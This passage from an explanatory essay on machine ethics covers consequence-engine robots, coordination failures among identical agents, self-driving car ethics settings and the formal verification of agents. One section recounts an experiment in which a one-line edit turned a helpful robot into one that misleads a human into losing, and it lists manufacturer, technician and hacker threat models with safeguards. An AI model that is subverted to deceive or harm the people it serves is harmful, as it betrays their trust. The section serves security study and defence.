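| Walk on ice | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | blocks door | blocks door | blocks door |
| Toy on the stairs | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | picks it up | leaves it | picks it up |

The threshold leaves the man free on ordinary days, but it also makes the robot leave a toy on the stairs, even though removing it wouldn't restrict anyone's liberty. The designer must decide how much avoidable harm to ignore and over what period to count it. The period matters because ten walks have a combined predicted harm of 1.0, although no single walk reaches the threshold.

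The NAO engine used a threshold of 0.2 for the difference between the safety values of its options. Vanderelst and Winfield report that they chose the parameters of the curve that converts distance from danger into a safety value arbitrarily, and that other parameters gave similar results in their experiments. On that curve, moving someone 9 cm can be enough to cross the threshold if they are about 25 cm from danger, but someone 40 cm away can never gain 0.2, however far the robot moves them. A numerical threshold can therefore have ethical consequences that nobody chose.

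Weighting lost liberty gives the right result in the toy example, but the designer must now decide how much liberty counts against harm. When it is icy, the robot keeps the man in if the weight is 0.2 and lets him go if it is 0.4. The designer must also decide how to measure lost liberty, including whether stopping a man who understands the risk counts as a greater loss than stopping one who is confused and thinks it is summer.

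A third option is to forbid the robot from blocking anyone who understands the risk and wants to go out, which is close to Dennis and Fisher's suggestion for the smoker. This avoids the exchange rate, but someone must define "understands" and accept that the man may go out in a blizzard.

### How a helpful robot became aggressive

Even a well-chosen rule can do harm if somebody changes it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested how large a change it would take to cause harm in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball.

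Two NAO robots stood in an arena with two floor buttons, one correct and one wrong. One robot represented a human player and walked towards a button. Only the other, its assistant, had information on which button was correct. About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the player was heading for and compared five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the player would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each robot from 0 to 1, with higher scores for being farther from the wrong button.

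The researchers ran three versions of the program that differed in a single line, which set the value the assistant tried to maximise:

| Version | Value maximised | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the player's value | does nothing | points to the correct button, and the player switches |
| Competitive | its own value | takes the correct button and blocks the player | takes the correct button and lets the player lose |
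| Aggressive | the player's value, with a minus sign | points to the wrong button, and the player switches | does nothing |

The demonstration was small, and the human was played by a robot programmed to always follow the assistant's pointing. A real person might stop trusting the assistant after one bad tip. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do.

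Some designs isolate ethics in one component to make verification easier. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield saw another advantage in this approach, since a robot could carry several versions of the component and switch between them. But it also gives an attacker a small, well-defined target. Ranking several principles does not remove the problem, because an attacker may only need to reverse the ranks, as in the program printed for Ethan's brake-failure scenario.

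A model checker could detect the changed line, because the competitive and aggressive versions both choose actions that are worse for the player when better ones are available. But the check covers only the version engineers ran it on, so they would also need to confirm that the robot is still running that version.

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways the ethics could go wrong in practice, and possible safeguards:

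- **A dishonest manufacturer** could build in behaviour that exploits users. No technical measure would prevent this, though standards and the fear of exposure might discourage it.
- **A user or technician** could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. The best protection is to have no adjustable ethics settings.
- **A hacker** could alter the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, as would requiring the robot to authenticate its rules with a secure server, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

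If authentication failed, the robot would carry on without its explicit ethics. A robot beside the hole would then let the person fall, so an attacker could prevent a rescue just by cutting the connection.

In *The dark side of ethical robots*, a 2016 Robohub post, Winfield wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, provided the rules were secure. But by 2018, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

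The argument is weaker for cars than for the assistant in the shell game. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack robots without explicit ethics, but think that turning those robots into weapons would be much harder. But a driverless car already has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, so it would have much of what an attacker needs even without an ethical component.

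### The case for one simple rule

A single safety rule keeps a robot's explanations short, at least when one option is clearly safest. In *Responses to a Critique*, Winfield argues that an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot "why did you just do that?" or "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. Over time she could learn to predict the robot, and might come to trust it. But a single rule does not guarantee predictable behaviour, as the dithering e-puck showed.

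One rule is also much cheaper to verify, because each further law multiplies the combinations that a checker has to search.

For some machines, weighing concerns other than safety could be dangerous. Adam Poulsen, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique*, argues that a surgical robot should not make ethical decisions during an operation, because interrupting its task could injure the patient. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had imagined a drunk woman trying to escape a violent partner in a car with a breathalyser that controls the ignition. A device that never lets a drunk person drive would trap her, while one that weighed the consequences might let her drive, and she might then kill two other people. Poulsen prefers the device with safety built in and no discretion.

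A safety rule suits the surgical robot because people have already dealt with the other concerns. The patient has consented, and the surgeon has decided that the operation is worthwhile. In a home, questions of consent and privacy come up throughout the day, often when only the robot is there to respond.

### Is the problem having one rule, or what the rule contains?

A single rule can cover many concerns. Vanderelst and Winfield explain that their engine reduces all the predicted outcomes to one number, and that how it does this determines which ethics the robot has. The weighted rule for the door is also a single rule, and it respects the man's liberty on ordinary days. Vanderelst and Winfield take a rule for medicine reminders from the Andersons that also respects the patient's liberty, since the robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of taking the medicine and the harm of skipping it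 are both below a threshold.

The hidden cigarettes and the blocked door are therefore failures of the rule's content, which covered only physical harm. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who reached a similar verdict on the Bristol robot. She accepted that it takes into account "one kind of moral consideration", but not that it can choose the right action all things considered. The robot that let itself be destroyed had a different fault, because its engine did count the destruction but strict priority kept that from affecting the choice.

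Putting more into one rule creates other problems. Dennis and Fisher accept that, very abstractly, ethical reasoning might aim to maximise human well-being, but they doubt that anyone can easily write this as a function. They conclude that designers must break well-being down into features such as safety and privacy, then decide how to balance them. A broader rule can still fail, as with the smart home whose theory covered benefits, harms and intentions but which would not evacuate people from a fire.

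A robot also needs more information to follow a broader rule. To respect the smoker's choice, it would have to find out what the owner wants and how strongly. Dennis and Fisher describe this as a process of discovery that comes before any decision to intervene. A simulator that predicts where people will walk cannot provide this information, so the robot would have to ask.

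## What goes wrong when every agent follows the same rule?

A better rule could fix the robot that blocks the door, but some faults appear only when many agents share a rule, however good it is. Critics of uniform designs make two complaints. Identical agents may each act sensibly and still do badly as a group, and a rule that suits one person may not suit another. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, since a fleet of robots could coordinate perfectly while enforcing values that half its users reject.

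### Two robots, two people

Suppose that A and B are walking towards danger and two identical robots are close enough to help. Each robot has time to block one person. The robots have the same information, cannot communicate, and run the same deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. Four things could happen:

| Robot 1 goes to | Robot 2 goes to | People saved |
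|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | B | 2 |
| B | A | 2 |
| B | B | 1 |

The program can never produce the two middle rows. Whatever sends robot 1 to A also sends robot 2 to A, so B comes to harm even though there were enough robots to save both people. If each robot tosses a coin instead, the four rows are equally likely and the pair saves both people half the time. If the designer assigns A to robot 1 and B to robot 2, the pair saves both every time.

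Random choice works less well in larger groups. If n robots each pick one of n people at random, the chance that they all pick different people is n!/nⁿ, which is 22% when n is 3 and less than 4% when n is 5.

Real robots never stand in exactly the same place, and in the e-puck trials small differences in position decided whom the robot went to. But such differences help only if the rule uses them. Under the rule "go to whoever is in greater danger", both robots pick the same person wherever they stand, and better sensors make them do so more reliably. The rule "go to whoever is nearest" sends two robots on opposite sides to different people, but it sends both to A if both are nearer to A.

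### Breaking the tie

Computer scientists call this problem symmetry breaking. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace it to a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin that identical, deterministic processors without names cannot take on different roles. They trained agents on a game that rewards players only if they choose different actions. With two players, the deterministic methods they compared succeeded about half the time, no better than random choice. Patil and colleagues then had each agent draw a random number and broadcast it, which put the agents in order, and the success rate rose to 100%.

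The ranking mattered more than the randomness. In a combat game, agents given unstructured noise instead of the ranking won nothing. The method failed when a third player joined a three-action game that the agents had trained on in pairs.

If two robots each share k random bits, they tie with probability 1/2^k. With one bit, the scheme fails half the time, like the coin toss, and with ten bits it fails about one time in a thousand.

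Robots can also separate without communicating. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, describe two robots that start between two charging bays, each with room for one. Each robot keeps a running number, called an opinion, for how far it leans towards each option, and updates it as it watches the other robot move. Near the balance point the number is very sensitive, so a slight difference between the robots grows quickly until one goes left and the other right. Qi and colleagues establish conditions under which this works, but only for two agents, and only if the other agent will accept one of the workable outcomes.

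In both solutions, every agent runs the same program. The two rescuers therefore need a shared rule that also covers coordination, such as "whoever drew the higher number takes A", rather than different ethics.

Sameness is an advantage when agents have to match each other, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. In an example from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of one language model each chose an option without communicating. They did best by choosing the same option, though each preferred a different one. Both picked option A, which earned them 3 and 2 points. Under the standard game theory benchmark, in which each player randomises, they would have averaged 1.2 points each.

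### Identical agents in practice

In the Bristol group's corridor tests, two robots with consequence engines had a mild clash when both turned into the same space. Agents built on language models show the problem more clearly. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested teams of identical agents on shared tasks. Agents that acted only on what they observed chose the same target, or crowded round the same kitchen station while none prepared the ingredients it needed. When five of these agents shared a pool of resources, none had a reason to limit what it took. The paper also reports that giving each agent a public role did not help the simpler methods, because they made no use of it. A fixed rule for spreading out also failed on tasks where the agents had to meet.

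*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) finds that more capable models can worsen a group's collective result when resources are limited.

A tie-break rule can also seem right but be wrong. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule that the model Opus 4.5 wrote for a game in which two players try to pick the same one of five levers. The players number the levers differently, but each can see which lever the other has picked. If both switch to the other's lever, they swap places and still don't match. Under the model's rule, each player starts with lever 1, switches if the other player's lever has a higher number than their own, and otherwise stays. According to the model's explanation, one player would then switch while the other stayed.

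The rule fails whenever the players start on different levers. Each starts on the lever it numbered 1 and sees the other on a higher number, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on the lever it numbered 1, which is lower than its own, so both stay where they are for the rest of the game. If the numberings are random, the players start on the same lever, and so succeed, in only one game in five. If each player tossed a coin to decide whether to switch, they would meet after two further rounds on average. A model checker would easily find this fault if the model included both players.

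Driverless cars provide a city-scale example. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before they go on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The same precaution had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests arrived in a concentrated spike. The backlog delayed responses, and in some cases the delays added to congestion.

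Cars can overload a control centre even when none of them malfunctions. Suppose the centre can answer ten requests a minute. If a hundred cars each send one request every twenty minutes, the centre receives five a minute, which it can handle. With a thousand cars, it receives fifty a minute, and the queue grows by forty every minute.

Qi and colleagues cite news reports of cars from one company blocking each other at narrow junctions and in car parks, and attribute the deadlocks to identical strategies. This explanation is plausible, but a picture of stuck cars does not establish the cause. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* covers three Waymo cars that blocked a street the same month. The woman who filmed them thought they had collided.

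### Why a proof about each robot misses the failure

Each of the two robots predicts that someone will fall whatever it does. Going to A therefore satisfies the property that Dennis and colleagues proved in 2015, which allows a fall if every alternative also involves one. Both robots go to A, so B falls. A checker that examined the robots one at a time would find nothing wrong with either.

The requirement that fails is about the pair:

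♦(safe(A) ∧ safe(B))

The property to check is that A and B are eventually both safe. To test it, a checker needs a model containing both robots. Two copies of the 2015 engine that can receive different predictions would produce about 4.3 billion combinations, and checking one property would take 15 years at the 2015 speed. Modelling only the choice between A and B would take far less computation, but someone would have to justify leaving out the rest.

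A group can also succeed when one of its members would fail a check. A robot that ignored danger and always went to the person on the left would be a poor rescuer alone, but if it worked with a robot that always went to the person on the right, the pair would reach both people.

Chopra and Singh (2018) make the point more broadly in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*. They adapt an example in which a lender's program never uses race but increasingly turns down creditworthy black applicants. The outcome is discriminatory even though a regulator finds that the lender broke no fair-lending rule, was not negligent and did not foresee the result. They conclude that ethical judgements should apply to the whole system of people, organisations, machines and rules, and that its members should revise it when its results conflict with their values.

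### One rule for people who disagree

Coordination would not settle whose values the shared rule should contain. The best-known evidence of disagreement comes from the Moral Machine, a website that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors decide who should die in accidents a self-driving car cannot avoid. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of largely Asian countries and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones.

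Differences in how strongly countries hold their preferences matter only when those preferences conflict. Two countries that favour children and larger groups will both choose two children over one old man. But they may disagree about whether to choose one child or two old men. If they do, a single worldwide rule would have to overrule one of them.

Scholars disagree about how much weight these answers deserve. The visitors were volunteers, so they did not represent their countries' populations. Chopra and Singh call studies of opinion about such dilemmas "little more than parlor games". The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović points out that even a representative majority can be wrong. But Keeling (2019) defends the relevance of these cases to automated vehicles, including against the objection that they will never happen.

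In a newer kind of survey, people weigh risks instead of certain deaths. Krügel showed a representative sample of people in Germany interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a self-driving car should position itself. Their choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users. These choices are closer to what cars do every day, since a car that gives a cyclist more room may move nearer to a lorry.

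Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that ethics always involves several parties, because it combines one party's concern for another with a notion of justice. They therefore object to treating ethics as a property of one machine. A software agent acts for one person, but its actions also affect others who may hold different values. When a phone's agent sets the ring volume, for example, it affects the caller, the owner and everyone nearby. An agent that always ranked safety above privacy might ring loudly for any call from the family, even in a library.

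The right ranking of values can also change for one person, depending on the situation. Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who is visually impaired and values safety above privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When he travels with Dave, a friend he trusts, he no longer needs to give up privacy. Asking Charlie for a general ranking would miss this change, and the researchers add that answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do. They want agents to learn from people's actions and from the approval or disapproval of others.

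Murukannaiah and colleagues separate the stance of each agent from that of the system, which also has to decide how to combine people's preferences. Suppose one ringing policy gives the caller and the phone's owner a satisfaction score of 9 each and the library's readers 0, while another gives all three a score of 5. A system that maximises the total picks the first, with 18 against 15, while one that minimises inequality picks the second. They propose verifying the system separately, then checking the agents on the assumption that they work within it.

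This is a strong argument against a fixed ranking of values for everyone, but a weaker one against a common procedure, because every phone could run the same program and take the preferences of those present as input. The people who share the system would still need one answer on whether to prioritize totals or equality.

### The case for uniform self-driving cars

The case for making every car follow the same rule is strong because one person's choice of rule puts others on the road at risk. In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 1,928 people in the United States about cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or pedestrians. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their article with notes. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing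 the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

People were less keen to own a car that minimised deaths. Asked to imagine riding with a relative, participants rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with such a law.

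Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that such a law would nevertheless be in everyone's interest. Bracanović quotes the central steps of their argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. If people choose their own settings, those who choose to minimise deaths will find that selfish drivers take advantage of them, and will switch. Everyone then ends up with a selfish car and a higher risk of dying. Only the state can prevent this, by requiring every car to follow one maxim: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

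*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) presents their example, in which three people are in two cars and each person is equally likely to be in either car. One person dies if the cars minimise harm, and an average of 1.5 die if the cars have selfish settings. One way to get these figures is to suppose that one person travels alone, two travel together, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Cars that minimise deaths always sacrifice the person who is alone. With selfish cars, the result depends on which car can decide. If each is equally likely to be the one that decides, the accident kills one person half the time and two the other half.

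The same assumptions give each person's own risk of dying in such an accident:

| Your car's setting | Other car minimises deaths | Other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the other car does, a selfish setting lowers your risk by 1/6, the probability that you are alone and your car decides. But if everyone chooses the selfish setting, everyone's risk rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma.

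### Testing the argument

The table assumes that people care only about their own survival. Your setting matters only when you are alone and your car decides, and then it determines whether you or two other people die. Anyone who values a stranger's life at more than half their own would therefore choose to minimise deaths even without a law requiring it. Krügel's survey suggests that some people might do this, at least when the sacrifice is a small risk. But Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

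The argument also depends on everyone being equally likely to travel alone. A commuter who always travels alone would die in all of these accidents under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. For someone who always travels with a companion, the mandatory setting cuts the risk from a half to zero. The law still saves lives overall, but it is not in the lone commuter's interest.

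A law requiring self-driving cars to minimise deaths could also reduce sales. Suppose that ordinary traffic kills 100 people a year in some region, that self-driving cars would cut this to 10 if everyone used them, and that the law would cut it further to 9. If the law makes a share q of people keep driving themselves, the number of deaths is 100q + 9(1 − q), which is below 10 only if q is less than about 1.1%. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could cause more deaths through delay than it prevents, though they add that public feeling may change.

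Incentives can also be changed without a law. In *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) study games in which self-interested agents can settle into unethical behaviour because no agent gains by being the only one to change. When they added penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts, learning agents in a simulated littered street settled into civil behaviour. For cars, a higher insurance premium for selfish settings could work the same way if it outweighed the one-sixth reduction in risk.

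Finally, the maxim needs its own tie-break. Suppose two cars, each carrying one passenger, face a head-on collision on a mountain road. If only one swerves off the road, its passenger dies and the other lives. If both swerve or neither does, both passengers die. Two identical deterministic cars in identical positions will do the same thing, so both passengers would die under a law that only requires the cars to minimise harm.

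Uniformity at least makes this fixable, because one regulator could add the rule "the car going uphill swerves" to every car. Cars with different rules would first need a common rule. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, lists as an open question which norms agents should follow when they disagree, and notes that it is hard to get many agents to agree on even one norm.

### A knob, or no setting at all

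In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) would leave the choice to the passenger. Their imagined knob has three settings: altruistic, which favours other people; impartial, which minimises deaths; and egoistic, which favours the passengers. If no passenger is at risk, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

Their reasons are partly legal. A driver who kills to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who decides the same thing in advance is in no danger, so the defence may not apply. The knob lets someone whose life is at stake make the decision, though that person might still owe compensation and pay more for insurance.

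A finer version sets a weight between 0 and 1 for the passenger's life and gives the remainder to other people. Suppose the weight is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and driving on would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted risk of driving on would drop to 0.28 and the car would drive on, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve. With the original probabilities, the car swerves for any weight below about 0.64, so it would swerve even if the passenger valued their own life at 1.7 times a stranger's.

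The knob allows for differences between passengers, but it does not change the incentives in the table. Pedestrians, who have no knob, bear part of the harm.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. A selfish setting treats other people merely as means to the passenger's survival. A mandatory setting treats whoever it sacrifices the same way, and replaces the passenger's moral judgement with the state's. Bracanović also offers a utilitarian objection, comparing such settings to a lottery that kills healthy people for their organs. The lottery might save lives each time and still do more harm through the fear it spread. Bracanović instead proposes a car with no rule for choosing one life over another. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving likewise held that nobody may offset one human life against another.

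Removing the rule would still leave a choice about how to distribute risk. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk in ordinary traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid the question. Leaving an ethics setting out of every car would also be a single policy for everyone, and its effects on different road users would depend on how engineers had tuned the steering and brakes.

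### One document for every copy

Uniformity is normal among language models, because all copies of a model share the same trained weights and a single document from the developer, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how they should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution acknowledges the risk that, because the copies are the same, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. Both documents let businesses and users adjust some of a model's behaviour within limits, more like a knob with a restricted range than a single mandatory setting. This accommodates some differences in values, but the developer still sets the limits for users in countries that might each have chosen different ones. It also doesn't solve coordination problems, since two copies with the same instructions can still choose the same action when they need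 to act differently.

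## Can agents with different or changing ethics still be verified?

Researchers have proposed several ways to let an agent's ethics vary between people, places or times. Whether engineers can still verify such an agent depends on what they want to prove. A proof about the procedure, for example that the agent always takes the best option under its current ranking, can still hold after the ranking changes. Other proofs concern the outcome in a particular case, for example that a smart home evacuates people from a fire, and engineers have to repeat these whenever the values change.

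### Switching values with the context

Juno, the agent that runs the smart home, changes its values to suit its circumstances. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the designer writes a default set of values and a list of contexts. Each context has a guard, which is a formula that is true when the agent is in that context, and an update, which lists the values to change. In every cycle, Juno refreshes its beliefs, resets its values to the defaults, and applies the update of every context whose guard is true. The reset keeps an earlier context's values from carrying over. The ethical reasoner then determines which actions are permissible.

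In one of their examples, an energy-saving system checks the house every ten minutes and turns off a light if the total utility of doing so is above zero. Having the light off always adds 1 to the total, and poor visibility subtracts 10, except at night, when it subtracts nothing.

| Time | Effect of turning the light off | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | no change in visibility | 1 | turn off |
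| Evening | poor visibility, −10 | −9 | leave on |
| Night | poor visibility, 0 | 1 | turn off |

Several contexts can apply at once, so Juno requires any two that overlap to agree on every value they both set. The order of the updates then doesn't matter, but exceptions are awkward to write. In one version of the smart home, being awake at night has a utility of −1. Suppose the designer wants this utility to be 0 during a fire. Adding this to the fire context breaks the requirement, because a fire can happen at night. A new context for "night and fire" breaks it too, since it overlaps with "night". The designer has to narrow the original guard to "night and no fire". Dennis and colleagues leave open how an agent should resolve contexts that really do conflict.

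The proof covered every combination and sequence of contexts, and showed that the house attempts an evacuation whenever it believes there is a fire. The contexts depend on about six facts: whether it is night, whether people are awake, whether there is a fire, whether the children are noisy, whether a parent is watching television, and whether a parent is wrapping presents. If these vary independently, there are 64 combinations and 4,096 steps from one to the next, which is small for a model checker.

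Dennis and colleagues expect users to edit these values, for instance when parents change their minds about screen time. Trial and error may be good enough for edits that affect the use of a games console, but not for edits that affect how the agent responds to a fire. If an edit breaks the fire property, the checker's counterexample shows the user what went wrong.

### Choosing among moral theories

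Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, object to building an agent on any single theory, because such an agent will act against people who hold a different one. Their example is a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows ethical egoism on the owner's behalf bakes them, while a utilitarian robot refuses because of the harm to public health.

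They propose a standard format for recording moral theories, in three layers. The top layer lists what any theory must specify, such as whose interests count and whether consequences matter. The middle layer holds standard theories, and the bottom layer holds each person's own version. Rautenbach and Keet worked through three cases with four theories:

| Case | Utilitarian | Egoist | Divine command | Kantian |
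|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway train will kill five people unless the system diverts it towards one worker | divert | divert | do not divert | do not divert |
| Mia, an alcoholic who is already drunk, asks her care robot for more alcohol | refuse | refuse | either | serve her |
| A smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal | tell the police | tell the parents | tell the police | tell the police |

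These verdicts come from arguments made on paper, and some are open to dispute. The Kantian robot serves Mia because refusing would use her as a means to the robot's own goal of healing her. Juno also has a Kantian test, but it allows using someone as a means if one of the action's goals benefits that person. If the goal is Mia's health, Juno's test permits the refusal. Two programs described as "Kantian" can therefore disagree about the same drink, so a proof has to refer to the formal rules rather than the name of the theory.

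The format treats utilitarianism as five principles, one for each level of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Users can remove any they reject as long as one remains, which gives 31 versions. They also set two percentages for how intoxicated or distressed someone can be before their requests lose weight. With whole percentages, there are 316,231 combinations in total. A checker does not need to try them all if the robot only tests whether a person is over each limit. For example, Mia is 85% drunk and her limit is 30%, but any limit below 85% would have the same effect. Two yes-or-no facts can therefore replace the percentages, which leaves 31 × 4 = 124 cases.

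So far, a computer can check only that a recorded theory has all the required parts. The format does not allow changes while the agent is running, and Rautenbach and Keet treat any edit as a new theory, because even a small edit can reverse a decision. This restriction would help a checker, which needs a fixed set of rules. When two principles conflict, the agent reports the conflict to its user and makes no decision. That may suit a digital assistant, but not a robot that sees someone walking towards a hole and has no time to ask its user.

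### One arbiter, several kinds of evidence

The ethical arbiter that Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018 allows variation elsewhere, in the separate components that supply it with evidence about concerns such as safety and privacy. Each component converts its findings into logic or equations. Dennis and Fisher want the arbiter to be declarative, meaning that its program states the rules for a good choice without listing the steps for calculating it. This makes the program easier for people to read and for a tool to check.

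In *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) built a general version of the ethical governor from three kinds of agent: one gathers evidence, one arbitrates and one carries out the decision. They tried it on two case studies, one with a utilitarian arbiter and one with an arbiter that uses deontic logic.

Engineers can replace an evidence component without repeating the proof about the arbiter, as long as the new component produces the same kinds of verdict. A better camera would change how often the verdicts are right but not how the arbiter handles them. Adding a concern, however, gives the checker more combinations to search. If each concern can favour either of two options or rate them equal, four concerns give 81 combinations and five give 243. Richer evidence, such as how severe or how certain a harm is, would add more.

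### Agents that judge one another

Agents with different ethics may also need to decide whether to trust each other. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a method of judgement for this, known as Ethicaa. An agent reaches a judgement in four steps:

1. **Awareness.** It forms beliefs about the situation and works out what it desires.
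2. **Evaluation.** It lists the actions that are possible and the ones that would satisfy a desire.
3. **Goodness.** It uses its values and moral rules to mark some actions as moral. For example, giving to a poor person is generous, and generosity towards the poor is moral.
4. **Rightness.** It tests each action against several ethical principles, which it has ranked. The rightful actions are those that satisfy the highest-ranked principle that any action can satisfy.

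The agent judges another agent by running the same steps and checking whether the other's action is among the rightful ones. It can use its own beliefs and values, or substitute some or all of the other agent's.

In the demonstration, Little John gives money to Peter, and Robin Hood judges him. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, while Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person. None of Robin Hood's eleven options is at once possible, desired and moral, so his first principle selects no action. Giving to Paul is his only rightful action because it alone satisfies his second principle.

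| | Using Robin Hood's beliefs | Using Little John's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is poor | Paul | Peter |
| Verdict on the gift to Peter | unethical | ethical |

Robin Hood's values are the same in both columns. The verdicts differ because the two agents disagree about a fact. A system that mistook this for a moral disagreement might try to correct the agents' ethics instead of their factual beliefs.

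The program is written in logic, so anyone can rerun a judgement and trace how it came about. Cointe and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and do not prove general properties of it. It fails one reasonable requirement, that an agent should condemn only actions that break one of its own moral rules. When Robin Hood judges by his own beliefs, he condemns everything except a gift to Paul, so he would call Little John unethical for standing still. Judging by the other agent's beliefs is fairer but depends on that agent's honesty, because Little John could excuse a gift to a rich friend by claiming to believe the friend was poor.

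Such mistakes matter more if agents act on their judgements. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that use these judgements to build an image of how ethically others behave, which can guide cooperation.

### Proving properties of several agents

Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, show how to turn conflicting rules into properties that a theorem prover can handle. In their terms, a moral rule restricts a variable to certain values in a given situation. One rule keeps a car at or below 30 km/h on ice, and another keeps it at or above 80 km/h on a motorway. An ethical rule ranks the moral rules. If caution on ice comes first, the method produces three kinds of property:

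- If the first rule applies, the car obeys it.
- If only the second rule applies, the car obeys that one.
- If both apply and some speed satisfies both, the car chooses such a speed.

No speed is both below 30 and above 80, so on an icy motorway only the first property has any effect, and the car slows down. The method cannot yet handle rules that link two variables, such as lowering the speed limit when the car turns sharply.

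In Mermet and Simon's larger case, three agents arrange a meeting. A proposes a date. C refuses it and must give A and B a reason. C's first rule is not to hurt anyone, and its second is to tell the truth. Of the four possible reasons, two would hurt A and one would hurt B. Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A, and the same formulas apply to B.

| C's real reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
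|---|---|---|
| C is seeing A's wife | C is ill, or C crashed B's car | the truth |
| C is ill | the truth | the truth |
| A is bad at organising meetings | C is ill, or C crashed B's car | the truth |
| C crashed the car that B lent | the truth | any of the other three |

In the top row, C must hide the affair from A but must tell B about it, since it does not hurt B. If B mentions it to A, A is hurt even though C has satisfied every property. The properties apply to each answer separately, so finding this fault would require a model in which A and B can talk to each other.

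The method handles only two moral rules and one variable at a time. In the general example, one rule has two cases, the other has three, and the ranking reverses in some situations. This already produces 22 formulas for each variable. Mermet and Simon derive the properties by hand and explain how their proof system could establish them, but they report no completed proof or running times. A follow-up by Bonnet, Mermet and Simon, *Formal verification of moral values in MAS*, extends the approach to moral values.

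GDT4MAS, the proof system behind this work, avoids some of the growth in cases as agents are added. According to *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents*, it verifies each agent independently and takes the others into account only in proofs that depend on interaction. But the gossip about A's wife is such an interaction, and a proof can cover it only if someone has thought to model it.

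### Agents whose values change as they learn

In the designs above, people write every change to an agent's values. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) argue that agents should keep learning because social norms change. They accept that fixed rules allow formal verification, citing the verified NAO robot, but object that such rules cannot adapt. They note that only one of ten approaches in Nallur's survey of machine ethics could learn continuously.

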